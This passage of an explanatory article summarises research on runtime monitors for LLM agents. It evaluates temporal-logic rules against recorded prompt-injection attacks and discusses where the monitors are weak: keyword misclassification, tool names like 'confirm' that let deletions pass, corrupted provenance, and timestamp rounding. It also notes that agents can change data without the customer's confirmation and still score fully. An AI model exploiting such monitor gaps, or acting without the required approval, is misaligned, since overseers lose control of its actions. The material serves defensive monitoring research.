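```
export(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24] consent(o)
```

Here MonPoly also has to store the time of each consent, so the precision of the log's clock matters. The study's test logs record time in whole hours. Suppose a log rounds times down to the hour, a user consents at 10:01 on Monday, and the agent exports the data at 10:59 on Tuesday. The logged times are exactly 24 hours apart, so the export passes although the consent is almost 25 hours old. The formula also doesn't limit each consent to one export, so the agent can export the same data repeatedly until the consent expires.

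MonPoly can also count events in a time window. One rule in the study forbids a third adjustment of the same device within six hours, and a shop could similarly limit refunds per customer. MonPoly is fast enough for this, having processed at least 52,000 events per second in the study. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used it to enforce privacy rules in running agent systems.

### What did the generic rules detect?

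Most of the recordings came from two benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. After each run, a program checks the accounts to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether the attacker succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues concentrated on GPT-4o's runs without a defence. They analysed 6,680 runs with an attack, of which 1,931 succeeded, and 123 runs without one.

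*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the other benchmark, a set of 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one chain, three ordinary file operations together destroy the only copy of a document. Language models generated the chains and tried out the calls in simulated environments, so the chains are not recordings of agents working for real customers.

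Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic rules of the form

G(*risky* → O *approved*).

The risky actions are deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data outside, and changing a setting or device. The researchers determined each call's type from keywords in the tool's name. The results were:

| Recordings | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC chains, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
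| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The last figure is far too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one run in 100 contains a successful attack. In 10,000 runs, the rules would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the other runs, so only about 2% of the alerts would be real. The researchers recommend using such rules to choose runs for a person to review.

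The 29.3% is also uncertain. With only 123 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, and some of the runs may not have been benign. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) mentions that AgentDojo also runs the attacker goals alone, as if a user had asked for them. In each of the four suites, the number of "benign" runs equals the number of user tasks plus the number of attacker goals, except for one banking run that the researchers excluded. The set therefore seems to include requests such as sending money to an attacker's account. Depending on how many alerts came from these requests, the rate for genuine user tasks could be from about 15% to 34%.

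Four monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also found that MonPoly and the researchers' own monitor agreed on every violation in 18 simulated medical evacuation runs. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the formulas correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules themselves are any good.

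Some harm also doesn't show in the type or order of calls. In R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, most of the harm is in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice. The generic rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in this set, and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### Why did the history make no difference?

AgentDojo's GPT-4o recordings contain no approvals at all. O *approved* is therefore false at every position, and the generic rule

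G(*risky* → O *approved*)

has the same verdicts as

G ¬*risky*.

The formula still mentions the past, but the result depends only on the type of the current call. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have flagged the same runs. Nearly the same is true of STAC, because only 6 of its 483 chains contain a call that looks like an approval.

This explains the results in the banking suite, where ordinary tasks such as paying bills require the agent to make payments. The five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks in that suite, but also 19 of the 24 runs without an attack. In the travel suite, which involves few payments or exports, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 3 of the 27 runs without an attack.

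Even the few approvals in STAC are doubtful. In one chain, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The rule accepts the deletion because the first tool's name contains "confirm", although every chain in STAC is an attack. The name doesn't show who confirmed the deletion, or whether the answer was yes. The keyword list also treats `request_approval` as an approval, which confuses asking for approval with receiving it, as CaMeLoT's approval rule does.

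Relying on names also caused some calls to be misclassified. The first keyword list contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed every later alert in their runs. After the researchers fixed this and a similar mistake, in which looking up past transactions counted as making a payment, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

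### Paying only known payees

The known-payee rule depends on a kind of history that AgentDojo does record. In a typical banking task, the agent reads a message, looks up past transactions and sends money. A payee counts as known if it appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. For GPT-4o's banking runs, the researchers compared this rule with the generic rule on payments:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
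|---|---|---|
| Flag every unapproved payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Flag only payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

(This comparison includes the banking run excluded earlier.)

The improvement on harmless runs amounts to five runs, and the confidence intervals of 26.7–62.9% and 11.5–43.4% overlap widely. The researchers therefore pooled 700 banking runs without attacks, from 28 sets of recordings that cover different models and some defences. The two rules gave different verdicts on 75 of these runs. In all 75, the generic rule raised an alert and the known-payee rule didn't. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

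2 × 0.5⁷⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³.

This exact McNemar test is less impressive than it looks because its result was bound to be one-sided. The known-payee rule only adds a condition to the generic one, so it can never flag a payment that the generic rule accepts. The size of the change is more informative. The known-payee rule removed alerts from 75 of 700 runs, or 10.7%, about half the improvement in GPT-4o's runs alone. The pooled runs also repeat the same few banking tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the rule would work on other tasks.

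A similar rule for email flags messages to people who don't appear in earlier directory or calendar data. It reduced alerts on harmless office runs from 7 to 5 out of 46, but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

### Where does a recorded fact come from?

Untrusted text that an agent reads can corrupt the recorded history and cause a monitor to accept a false claim as established. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tested a stricter definition of a known payee, which requires the payee to come from the response to a lookup the agent itself issued.

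Suppose the refund agent's second tool call is `read_order` for order 12. The runtime gives the call an identifier and attaches the same identifier to the result. If the result contains the customer's account number, the monitor can trace that number to the shop's order database. An account number from elsewhere in the conversation didn't come from a lookup, so the monitor doesn't treat it as known. Outside text can't change the link between call and result because the runtime creates it.

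None of the manipulations in the study worked under the stricter definition, and detection and alerts on harmless runs did not change. The two definitions therefore look equally good in any test without an attacker, even though only the stricter one is safe against this kind of manipulation. The study tested only one family of manipulations. Matching calls to results also doesn't help if someone has compromised the tool that answers the lookup.

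The researchers propose three further conditions. A trusted payee should have been known before the session began, an approval should name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee should require explicit confirmation. They couldn't test any of these because the recordings lack the necessary data.

### Did anyone have a chance to approve?

Better logging alone wouldn't have added approvals to AgentDojo, because each run has exactly one user message, which states the task. The agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a payment it proposes later.

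For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes anything:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Runs with an approval before the critical step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The critical step in STAC is the harmful last call, and in τ-bench it is a call that changes the database. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is for approval, so the researchers searched the customers' messages for permission. The same search in STAC found permission in 39 chains, but the permission came before the harmful step in only three of them.

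About 89% of the τ-bench runs change the database, so the agent had recorded permission in roughly 59% of the runs that needed it. In the others, the agent may not have asked for permission, or the search may have missed the customer's answer. The benchmark's scores don't show which happened. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent can receive full marks for a return the customer never confirmed, because the scoring doesn't check for confirmation.

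In STAC, unlike in τ-bench, the user is the attacker and would presumably approve the harmful step if asked. More user messages would therefore let the attacker satisfy the generic rules. A useful approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it, such as the refund shop's supervisor, and the rule has to specify who that is.

τ-bench contains no attacks, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure detection. They suggest combining its conversations with attack labels like AgentDojo's.

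### Twelve fields for one refund

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a log should have twelve fields. For the refund agent's payment on Monday, they could look like this:

| Field | Example | What a rule can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | Monday, 10:05 | The approval is less than 24 hours old |
| actor | refund agent | The agent made the payment, not an employee |
| tool | `pay_refund` | The agent may use this tool |
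| action | payment | Rules on payments apply, whatever the tool's name |
| object | order 12 | The order has no earlier refund |
| recipient | C7's card | The money goes to the original payment method |
| source | result of call 2, `read_order` | The card details came from a lookup |
| approval_id | A31 | This particular payment has an approval |
| session_id | conversation 507 | The payee was known before this conversation |
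| state_before | approved, €0 refunded | The payment was allowed at that moment |
| state_after | paid, €80 refunded | The payment had the right effect |
| trust_domain | the shop's order database | The source is one that the shop trusts |

The existing recordings include the tool and action. Between a third and a little over half of the AgentDojo and STAC runs also identify an object or a recipient. None of the recordings contains real timestamps or structured states before and after a call.

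The researchers argue that these fields take little work to record because the software has all of them when it calls a tool. That is plausible for the shop's own database but less so for an outside payment company. If the payment company's reply is lost, the log should list the new state as "unknown", because listing it as "unpaid" could lead to a second payment.

A field is only as reliable as the program that fills it in, so the runtime, not the language model, should copy the approval number from the approval service. The approval needs its own event, with the supervisor as the actor. The session number lets a monitor tell conversations apart, but rule 2 applies across all of them, so a monitor that starts each conversation with an empty history would miss last week's refund.

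The list has no field for the amount, although one of the researchers' conditions requires an approval to match that amount. In this example, the shop can calculate the amount from the states before and after the payment. The list also has no field that shows whether a call ran or was blocked.

### What can old recordings show about current agents?

Replaying the same runs is a fair way to compare rules, but it can't show what an agent would do after a monitor refused a call. The agent might ask for approval, try another tool or give up. In the live experiments described earlier, blocking affected how many tasks agents completed. So although 29.3% of harmless runs triggered an alert, the share of tasks that would fail under enforcement could be higher or lower.

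The timing of the alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alert came before the final harmful call, usually by one or two calls. In another 17.7% it came at that call, and in 29.9% there was no alert. But the generic rules react to every payment or email, so an early alert may concern a legitimate part of the user's task. Blocking that step might not stop the attack, especially if the harmful call isn't one of the five risky types.

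The agents have also changed. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that single attempts to make GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 pursue AgentDojo's attacker goals succeeded less than 1% of the time. The rate in the GPT-4o recordings was 28.9%, though the attacks were worded differently. The few attacks that still succeed may not resemble those in the recordings, so the 70.1% detection rate may not apply to them. The rate of false alerts could also change. A newer agent that looks up every payee before paying would trigger fewer alerts under the known-payee rule. One that completes more tasks would make more payments and might trigger more alerts under the generic rule.
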